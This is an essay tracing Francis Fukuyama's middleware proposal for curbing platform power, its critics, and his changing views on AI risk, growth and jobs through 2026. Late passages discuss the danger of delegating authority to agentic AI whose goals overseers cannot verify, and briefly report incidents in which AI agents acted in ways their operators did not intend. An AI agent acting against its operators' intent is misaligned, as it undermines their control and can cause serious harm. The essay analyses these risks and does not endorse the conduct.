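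In January 2020 the Program on Democracy and the Internet convened a working group on Google, Facebook, Amazon, Twitter and Apple. Fukuyama worked on its report with Barak Richman, Ashish Goel, Roberta Katz, Doug Melamed and Marietje Schaake, according to CIPE's *Francis Fukuyama on the Future of Technology and Democracy*. They started as an antitrust group. Fukuyama explained at a conference, transcribed in Hendrix's *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy* (2021), that they gave up that approach when they decided political power was the biggest problem. By then he was talking only about Google, Facebook and Twitter, as the main channels for political speech.

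The group published its report in November 2020. Fukuyama, Richman and Goel then made the case to a wider audience in *How to Save Democracy From Technology* (Foreign Affairs, 2021). They thought the economic case against the platforms was uncertain, because people value the services and nobody knows whether Instagram would have thrived if Facebook had not bought it. The political case seemed much clearer to them. A few companies decide which political news and opinions most people see, using ranking formulas that outsiders cannot inspect, and might sway an election deliberately or by accident. They compared this power to a loaded weapon on a table, which the people sitting there now probably won't pick up, but someone with worse intentions might later. Viewers who dislike Rupert Murdoch's Fox News can change the channel, but if Murdoch controlled Facebook or Google, he could alter the rankings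 without users noticing, and they would have few alternatives.

Less than two years later Elon Musk bought Twitter, so the example was well chosen. The authors did not show that any platform had ever changed an election result. They didn't need to, because democracies limit officials' power without waiting for officials to abuse it. But without such evidence it is hard to say how much trouble and expense a remedy would be worth.

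In *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), Fukuyama wrote that he was happy when Twitter and Facebook banned Donald Trump after the attack on the Capitol. He still thought that any supporter of liberal democracy should be troubled that private companies could silence a major political voice.

The group considered four other remedies and found each inadequate. Antitrust law deals mainly with economic harm. Breaking up Facebook might take ten years, and one of the pieces could then attract everyone again, because people join the network their friends are on. Government regulation of content might work in Germany or Denmark, where people trust the state and agree on more. Fukuyama asked whether a rule requiring balance in the United States would force broadcasters to give equal time to the claim that the 2020 election was stolen.

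Data portability would let users take their data to a competitor, but the most valuable data are records of behaviour, such as likes, clicks and searches. It is unclear who owns these records, and a like on Twitter has no exact equivalent elsewhere. Fukuyama pointed out that people had tried for twenty years to make medical records portable, without success. He thinks privacy law is worth having for its own sake, but Google and Facebook already hold enormous amounts of data, so limits on collecting more could hurt new competitors most.

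### How middleware would work

The group's own proposal was middleware, software from independent providers that would let each user choose who filters and ranks what a platform shows them. Suppose a Facebook user wants a journalism school, rather than Facebook, to rank her news feed. (The *Foreign Affairs* article imagines such schools as providers.) She reads the school's explanation of how it ranks stories and selects it in her Facebook settings. Facebook still removes child pornography and incitement to violence, then makes the remaining items available to the school's software through an API, which lets one program request data from another. The software moves well-sourced reporting up and unverified stories down, and might add labels such as "lacks context". Facebook shows her the feed in that order.

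Facebook would have to open its API and use the school's rankings. The authors thought Congress would probably have to require platforms to offer open and uniform APIs, so that a provider could work with several platforms, and set minimum standards for the providers. They expected advertising to fund the service, with Facebook sharing the revenue from each visit with the school. Since Facebook would resist this, the government would probably have to oversee the agreements. The school could see public posts and, with the user's consent, her own data, but Fukuyama did not want it to see what her friends had shared privately.

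It was harder to decide how much control to give the providers. If the providers took over the whole feed, the platforms would lose their direct connection with users and fight back. If they could only add labels, the article warned, the platforms would keep their power to decide what people see. The article favored something in between. By July 2021, however, Fukuyama had concluded that only a "lighter version" was politically feasible, which was close to the version his article had said would be too weak. He compared it to Twitter's warning labels and to NewsGuard, a browser plug-in that rates the credibility of news sources.

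Even a powerful middleware provider could not rank a post that the platform had already deleted. Fukuyama noticed this problem in 2021, when he read reports that platforms were taking down criticism of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and pro-Palestinian posts about Gaza. He wondered whether platforms should leave such material up and let middleware label it, but left the question open.

### What the critics said

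Fukuyama summarised the proposal for the *Journal of Democracy* in April 2021, and in July the journal published four responses. The most useful came from a supporter, Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who runs Stanford's programme on platform regulation. Keller (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, liked that middleware could reduce the platforms' power without violating the First Amendment, which prevents Congress from ordering platforms to delete lawful speech or carry particular messages. But she did not think anyone yet knew how to make it work.

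The hardest problem Keller raised was privacy. If her cousin posts a false claim about vaccines for friends only, should Keller's middleware provider be able to read it? Fukuyama said no, which protects the cousin's privacy but leaves the provider unable to respond to the claim. Keller estimated that a provider on Facebook might miss material from more than 80 per cent of users, while Facebook itself would see everything, giving it a large advantage. Allowing access has a bad precedent in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an outside company obtained the data of people whose friends had used an app. Keller also considered asking every friend for consent, but thought people would receive too many requests from companies they had never heard of.

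She also worried about cost. Facebook employed tens of thousands of moderators working in dozens of languages, which no small provider could match. Providers could share basic work, so that only one had to translate the lyrics of a viral Brazilian song. But a shared database might also spread the large platforms' judgements about what is acceptable, and users would get much the same feed from every provider. In the early 2000s, an earlier scheme, the Internet Content Rating Association, had invited outside groups to recommend or block websites. A church could have offered one list and Planned Parenthood another, but the groups never took part because the work was hard and unpaid.

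Fukuyama treated most of this as friendly advice. He conceded that middleware could not yet protect privacy on Facebook without permission from everyone in a circle of friends, though he thought the problem was smaller on Twitter and Google. When asked whether small companies could use AI to sort so much material, he said nobody knew. The objection about AI has probably weakened the most since 2021, because language models can now read and label posts much more cheaply than people can. Language models don't solve the privacy problem, which is about who may read a person's posts.

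Nathalie Maréchal (2021), then at the watchdog group Ranking Digital Rights, made a different criticism, about the business model. She thought the main trouble was targeted advertising, which gives platforms a reason to collect personal data and keep people looking at the screen. In *Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media*, Reisman (2021) summarises her argument that middleware companies funded by a share of advertising revenue would have the same incentive. If governments or foundations paid instead, she argued, providers would reflect the funders' priorities, and she doubted that users would pay. Dipayan Ghosh and Ramesh Srinivasan also wanted to address the business model first, through privacy law, open algorithms and more competition.

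Fukuyama replied that privacy law would not limit the platforms' power to amplify or suppress political messages. That may be right, but it doesn't answer Maréchal's point about incentives. Under Fukuyama's plan, the journalism school would earn more if its users stayed on Facebook longer, and angry readers may stay longer than well-informed ones.

Critics most often objected that people would choose providers that told them what they wanted to hear. Robert Faris and Joan Donovan (2021), both then at Harvard, feared that fragmenting the public would deepen polarisation. They also thought Fukuyama underestimated people who use open forums to spread lies and harass minorities. Fukuyama granted that somebody would certainly start a provider for Trump's supporters, and that it would reinforce their filter bubble. But he thought it illegitimate to use public or private power to suppress lawful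 speech, and he doubted that suppression works. When Facebook and Twitter restricted followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, many moved to smaller sites. He wanted to stop large platforms from pushing such material to people who had not asked for it.

His reply is only partly convincing. The First Amendment restrains the government but lets private companies remove what they like, so it rules out a censorship law without showing that Facebook's own moderation is illegitimate. His case against that moderation relies on the separate argument that no company should have so much power over political speech. His point about amplification is better, since users who chose a cautious provider would escape the platform's worst recommendations. But a choice of providers does little for people who would choose the conspiracy theories, and Faris and Donovan were most worried about those people.

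Fukuyama also called middleware "the most politically realistic way forward", mainly because it does not obviously favour either party. But Congress would have to make platforms open their systems and probably share their revenue. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), he added that the United States would need a new specialised agency because the government lacked the capacity to regulate digital companies. These changes would be hard to achieve in a political system he had called a vetocracy.

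### After 2021

Fukuyama's group built a prototype as a Chrome browser extension, and he and Goel demonstrated the concept at a Stanford conference that November. He was still defending the idea in March 2023, in the article *Why Middleware Is the Only Solution to Platform Power*. The following year, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center and the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, brought together about twenty engineers, activists, scholars and others to work out how to put middleware into practice. Fukuyama and Keller both contributed to the resulting paper, *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024).

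It is more cautious than the 2021 article. Hogg and colleagues concentrate on open services that users can combine, such as one that ranks posts and another that blocks abuse. They accept that middleware could worsen polarisation, help harassers or undermine privacy, and that it currently depends on the cooperation of the large platforms, most of which have not embraced it. X, formerly Twitter, had even become less cooperative. Block Party, an app that let people clear trolls out of their Twitter feeds, suspended that service in 2023 after X began charging high prices for access to its API.

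The paper is more hopeful about newer networks. Mastodon consists of many independently run servers that exchange posts using common technical rules, and Meta has made its own network, Threads, compatible with that system. Bluesky lets users choose among feeds and labelling services built by others. Fukuyama had cited Bluesky as a precedent in 2021, when it was still a Twitter project, and it is now perhaps the nearest thing to middleware in ordinary use. Its designers opened it without any law requiring them to. It is also much smaller than the platforms whose power worried the working group, so it shows that middleware can work technically but not that it can weaken Facebook or YouTube. Hogg and colleagues expected help from the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which requires some large platforms to work with other services and to support data portability, a remedy Fukuyama had dismissed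 as impractical.

In April 2025, a follow-up in Just Security, *Enabling a Thriving Middleware Market*, still called middleware only "a potentially promising solution" to the concentrated power of the platforms. Researchers have made some progress on privacy. Chand Rajendra-Nicolucci and Ethan Zuckerman answer Keller with an idea from the Cornell scholar Helen Nissenbaum, that privacy depends on the social norms of the setting in which people share something. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Third Party Social Media Middleware Can Protect Contextual Privacy* explains that privacy is therefore about more than who owns the data. On that view, it might be acceptable for software to read the cousin's post only to decide where her friend will see it, but not for a company to keep the post to sell advertising. That seems sensible, but someone would still have to check what the company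 did with the post.

Other researchers doubt that the new market would stay competitive. In work described by ProMarket, Madhavi Singh argues that a few companies could come to dominate middleware too, unless regulators guarantee access to APIs and keep platforms and middleware providers structurally separate. Fukuyama's own account of the platforms suggests the same risk. If software rewards size, the largest middleware company would have more money and data than its rivals, and millions of people might end up with the same new gatekeeper. It would probably have less power than Facebook, because users could more easily leave without losing their friends, but they would still have to make the effort to switch.

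## How did Fukuyama come to write about AI, and what changed by 2026?

Fukuyama writes about AI mainly in a column at Persuasion, the online magazine that Yascha Mounk founded in 2020. He had earlier helped start two other magazines, the first after a quarrel at *The National Interest*, which had published his end-of-history essay. In 2005 the Nixon Center, a Washington think tank, took sole control of *The National Interest*. The center leaned toward realism, the view that a country should deal with other governments according to their power and its own interests, regardless of how they treat their citizens. Fukuyama had just fallen out with the neoconservatives, but he still wanted American policy to support democracy, so he disagreed with the realists too. He and several colleagues left the editorial board and started *The American Interest* the same year. Adam Garfinkle, a former editor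 of *The National Interest*, ran the new magazine.

Jeffrey Gedmin, a former president of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, later took over as editor. In 2020 he and Fukuyama founded the magazine American Purpose, with Gedmin as editor and Fukuyama as chair of the editorial board. Marginal Revolution's post *American Purpose* carried the launch notice that October. The magazine aimed to defend liberal democracy in the United States, understand the threats to it abroad, and publish criticism of history, the arts, science and technology. It relied largely on donations. Its donor list includes one contribution above $100,000, from the Hewlett Foundation, two others above $25,000, and hundreds below $1,000. Fukuyama gave between $5,000 and $15,000.

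American Purpose ran into difficulties in 2024. Around the end of May, it told readers that Gedmin would also be interim head of the Middle East Broadcasting Networks. In June it asked for help in securing its future, and in July it published a statement by Fukuyama called "A New Beginning for American Purpose." The magazine then became a section of Persuasion, keeping its name and some of its writers. Persuasion describes the section as a continuation of the old magazine. It includes a column by Larry Diamond, a books podcast, and Fukuyama's column, "Frankly Fukuyama," which he brought with him.

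### Handing decisions to machines

Joseph Walker, an Australian podcaster, chose AI as the subject of a long interview, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, partly because Fukuyama had said so little about it. They probably spoke in the first half of 2025, since they discussed Elon Musk's cost-cutting in the Trump administration. Fukuyama was sure that AI would have huge consequences, unlike cryptocurrency, which he called useless, but he refused to predict most of them. He thought people would have learned little by asking Thomas Edison what electricity would do over the next century. He expected the usual gap between technological change and institutions' ability to adapt to be wider with AI.

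He was more definite about what AI lacks. The Turing test treats a machine as intelligent if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. Fukuyama called this ridiculous, since chatbots can already pass for people in many respects and nobody knows whether they feel anything. He borrowed the writer Robert Wright's example of a robot programmed to pull its hand out of a flame when a sensor detects heat. The robot acts as if it were in pain but may not feel any. For the same reason, he would not take a machine's angry behaviour as proof of thymos, the desire for respect at the centre of his theory. He admitted he had no idea how anyone would find out.

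Walker also asked whether a superintelligence, meaning an AI that exceeds human abilities, could design a better political order than liberal democracy. Fukuyama doubted it, arguing that political intelligence depends on context in a way that mathematical intelligence does not. A policy that works in one Indian state may fail in another, and the best leaders draw on experiences that help them understand other people. He also asked how people would react if the machine recommended rule by machines. McAuley described the interview in *Public ideas* as dampening far-out ideas about AI.

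Fukuyama's one serious worry about AI came from his work on how organisations delegate authority. He suspected that people would eventually let AI make decisions about life and death. In the 1990s he studied the US Army for RAND and found that it had learned from the German army to give junior officers wide discretion, because they could see what was happening and a distant general could not. For the same reason, Toyota let any assembly-line worker stop the whole line. In a 2013 article he argued that the right amount of delegation depends on how capable the subordinates are. The Federal Reserve can leave a lot to its economists, while airport screeners need simple rules.

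Fukuyama developed his concerns about AI in "Delegation and Destruction," which RealClearBooks listed on 16 June 2025, almost four months before his better-known essay on superintelligence. He wrote that he had "come to better appreciate the real dangers that this technology poses". One danger was misuse by people, which had already begun. His Instagram feed was full of convincing videos of events that had never happened, and he expected AI to help criminals raid bank accounts and attack power or water systems. The other was agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In the podcast version, *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, he warns that people will give machines too much authority. Every organisation must delegate to get anything done, but it loses control as it delegates more.

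The argument is good, but it needs more than the 2013 rule. If capability were all that mattered, a very capable AI should get at least as much freedom as the economists at the Federal Reserve. But the economists also have careers and reputations to lose, and their superiors have some idea of what the economists want. The people in charge of a machine may be unable to tell whether it is pursuing their goals, and a mistake about that does more harm when the machine is more capable.

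Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur and author, replied in the comments at Persuasion that calling AI an existential threat was "a wild exaggeration". He argued that AI systems are only tools with no desires, so the danger comes from the people who use them. He also thought agentic AI was "pretty much nowhere yet" and would take ten to twenty years to become part of ordinary work. That forecast has held up poorly, since by August 2026 Fukuyama himself was asking an AI agent for new features in his database program and running the results immediately. Kaplan may still be right that machines have no desires, but this does not answer the argument about delegation, because a system without desires can still do great damage if somebody gives it a badly chosen goal and the authority to pursue it.

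### Why intelligence is not enough

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, a blog post dated 8 October 2025 (Fukuyama, 2025), Fukuyama turned to the other side of the argument, the promise of abundance. He had heard serious people predict that AI would make rich economies grow by 10, 15 or even 20 percent a year, compared with the 2 or 3 percent that now counts as good. He argued that a shortage of intelligence does not hold growth back, and that humanity already has more brainpower than ever. He thought people in Silicon Valley overrate intelligence because they have a lot of one kind of it and because they got rich in software, where growth meets few physical limits.

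His best example is water supply. An engineer from a leading AI company (OpenAI, he later told Mounk) said in a presentation that AI would soon bring clean drinking water to poor countries. Fukuyama, who teaches cases on water supply in South Asia, pointed out that engineers already know what a good city system looks like and that getting one built is harder. Residents do not want to pay higher charges, and unionised workers at the water authority fear losing their jobs to automation. Shopkeepers object when crews dig up the street, and the finance minister would rather spend the money elsewhere. In many cities, armed gangs also buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. In Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, the government is too weak to enforce the law against them. This is the problem of state capacity from his earlier books, and AI could not fix it even if it described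 it perfectly.

He also argued that the physical world limits what superintelligence can do. Designers have to build things, watch them fail and try again, and he wrote that no amount of superintelligence could replace this process with simulation. That claim is too strong. In the same essay he praises AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which scientists used to work out slowly in the laboratory. Good simulation can evidently replace many physical trials, though probably not all.

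He argued more broadly that the planet cannot support eight billion people at an American standard of living, and that at 10 percent growth China, America and Europe would soon run out of land, water and energy. An economy growing by 10 percent a year doubles in a little over seven years and reaches almost eleven times its original size in 25. At 2.5 percent, doubling takes 28 years.

Nobody could sustain growth of 10 percent a year for long on one planet, since it would make the economy a thousand times larger in about 73 years. But the enthusiasts do not need it to last that long. China grew at roughly that rate for about three decades without AI, which shows that physical limits don't rule out such growth for a generation in a very large country. However, China was catching up with richer countries and could copy what they had already invented, so its record does not show that the richest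 economies could do the same.

The best case against Fukuyama is that AI could increase the supply of material things as well as ideas. The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make it in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). In ordinary economic models, a country can use part of this year's output to build more machines but cannot build more workers. Each extra machine therefore adds less output than the last, because there are fewer workers per machine, and growth slows to the pace set by new technology. If AI and robots could do nearly all human work, the country could build workers too. Robots could mine ore, build power plants and make more robots, and the larger workforce could make even more the next year. AI might also speed up invention by doing research. Erdil and Besiroglu thought it plausible that growth could be about ten times faster than today's, but they did not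 think anyone should be confident of it, partly because of physical bottlenecks and regulation.

Their argument exposes a gap in Fukuyama's. He treats materials as a fixed stock that machines would use up faster, but people can often get more copper or electricity by using more labor and equipment, though this isn't true of land or some environmental limits. His political argument is much harder to answer, because a robot that can lay pipe still needs permission to dig up the street. But it implies very uneven growth rather than slow growth everywhere. A country whose government was strong enough to let the robots build, or ruthless enough to ignore the people in the way, might grow very fast while the water mafia still held back growth in Dhaka.

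Fukuyama still has doubts. In August 2026 he told Mounk that Musk's prediction that people would not need money was absurd. He pointed to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which had shaken the world economy by cutting off oil and gas. But he also told Mounk that most wealth in a country like the United States comes from people providing services at computers, and that machines would replace them. That weakens his argument about a material limit, because the limit apparently does not apply to much of the economy. He could answer that once office work becomes nearly free, it will make up a smaller share of spending, and slower industries such as construction will hold back overall growth. He has the stronger argument about poor cities, but the question is still open for rich countries, and he seems too confident that 10 percent growth won't happen.

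Mounk takes a broader view in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, comparing the present change, at a conservative estimate, to the Industrial Revolution. He thinks AI could end material scarcity if people use it well, or make humans obsolete if they use it badly.

In the October essay, Fukuyama also relayed a doubt about whether machines can discover anything. He attributed it to "Eric Larsen", evidently meaning Erik Larson, who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). On this view, language models are good at searching existing knowledge but cannot perform abduction, the philosopher C. S. Peirce's term for coming up with a new hypothesis to explain a surprising fact. Fukuyama said he was in no position to judge.

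Mathematical results from 2026 weaken that doubt. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs, written by their AI systems, that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result settles a question from the late 1970s about which calculations are possible with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. The Riemann hypothesis, a far more famous problem about prime numbers, was also resolved with AI's help that month. A system that only retrieved what people had already written could not have done this. Larson could still say that humans had posed both problems, and that proving a known conjecture is different from guessing why an experiment came out wrong, but that is a much smaller claim than the one Fukuyama reported. Fukuyama's own argument about growth survives. Mathematicians can check a proof without construction or permits,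 so he should expect machines to advance fastest in mathematics.

### From waiting to slowing down

His next column on the subject was "What AI Hypists Miss," which You On AI Field Guide's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* dates to March 2026. He was still cautious about policy that spring. Asked about AI and democratic institutions in Aarhus University's *Fukuyama* (2026), he said his greatest fear was inequality, both within countries and between those that have advanced AI and those that don't. But he wanted to "wait and observe" before deciding whether AI would replace service workers or make them better at their jobs.

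By mid-August he had published "We Need an AI Regulator," and two readers at Persuasion raised objections. One thought that democracies might pick up the habits of the authoritarian governments they feared if they responded to AI with advance approval of models and emergency decisions by the executive. The other doubted that a government so close to the technology companies would regulate them in the public interest. The first reader wanted limits on the regulator, while the second wanted it to be strong enough to resist the industry. Fukuyama's work on delegation suggests an agency more like the Federal Reserve, with expert staff and wide discretion under broad goals set by elected politicians. That would help with the second objection if the agency could hire people who understand frontier AI, whom the companies also want. It would do less to address the first, because that reader feared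 giving a regulator wide discretion.

In September 2026 Fukuyama went further in "Why I Changed My Mind About AI Risk," which supported regulation and a negotiated slowdown of AI development. He placed himself between accelerationists, who expect abundance and oppose slowing down, and doomers, who expect disaster. The change was less sudden than the title suggests, because he had already accepted in June 2025 that AI posed real dangers. But only months after wanting to wait for evidence, he now thought those dangers serious enough to justify slowing the technology down. He still had doubts about explosive growth.

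Fukuyama's older argument about delegation could have led him most of the way to that position, and events had made it less hypothetical. People were giving AI agents real work, and in several incidents the agents had acted in ways their operators did not intend. People disagree about what those incidents mean. In October, Lehmann (2026) interviewed Jerry Kaplan about them in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, and Kaplan had not changed his mind about the doomers. Fukuyama had cited Kaplan favourably the year before on the future of robotaxis, so the two men disagree about the technology's danger rather than its usefulness.

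The two labels leave out many people who expect both abundance and danger. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is an obvious case. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he hopes that AI will greatly improve medicine and economic development, but he thinks humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power and may not be mature enough to use it. He also rejects "doomerism", by which he means treating the risks in a quasi-religious way.

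Supporters of a slowdown can also disagree about growth. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) propose that the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Even under that plan, growth would be "roughly doubling every year", and only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Fukuyama would presumably find those numbers absurd. He can still support a slowdown, because an AI system can attack a power grid or make a disastrous decision delegated to it without producing that kind of growth.

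### Jobs, wealth and the state

Fukuyama's view of work also changed, perhaps more than his view of AI's dangers. When Walker asked him in 2025 to imagine machines doing all the useful work, he resisted the premise, saying that human desires have no limit, so people would always find more to do. He expected work to become less onerous and more mental. He also rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, because people get dignity from being useful and would not feel respected just for existing.

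By August 2026 he was telling Mounk that people were understating the job losses and that many of AI's promoters were playing them down. He expected plumbers and electricians to still have work, but people who sit at computers to lose their livelihoods. This nearly reverses his earlier prediction that mental work would grow, since he now thinks that work is the most exposed. If he is right about both the jobs and the importance of dignity, a government could replace the lost wages and still face a great deal of anger.

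He was just as worried about who would gain from AI. Larger companies have an advantage in AI, as they do in other software, although AI also needs expensive data centers. He expects the leaders of the companies that build it to gain the most, while the middle of society loses income. He said the state might at some point be unable to counterbalance those companies. He compared them to Standard Oil, the trust that dominated American oil refining in the late nineteenth century, until a political backlash produced antitrust laws and the government broke it up.

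This does not depend on 10 percent growth. If the economy grows slowly while a few companies take over work that millions of people used to do, more of the companies' gain comes out of other people's incomes, and the political conflict could be worse than in a boom. The comparison with Standard Oil is more hopeful than Fukuyama makes it, because data centers, like refineries, stand on land a government controls, and they need electricity it can regulate. But officials have to be willing to use that authority against companies that can spend heavily on elections and that the government may depend on for AI. Fukuyama said it was not clear to him that future governments could control such companies.
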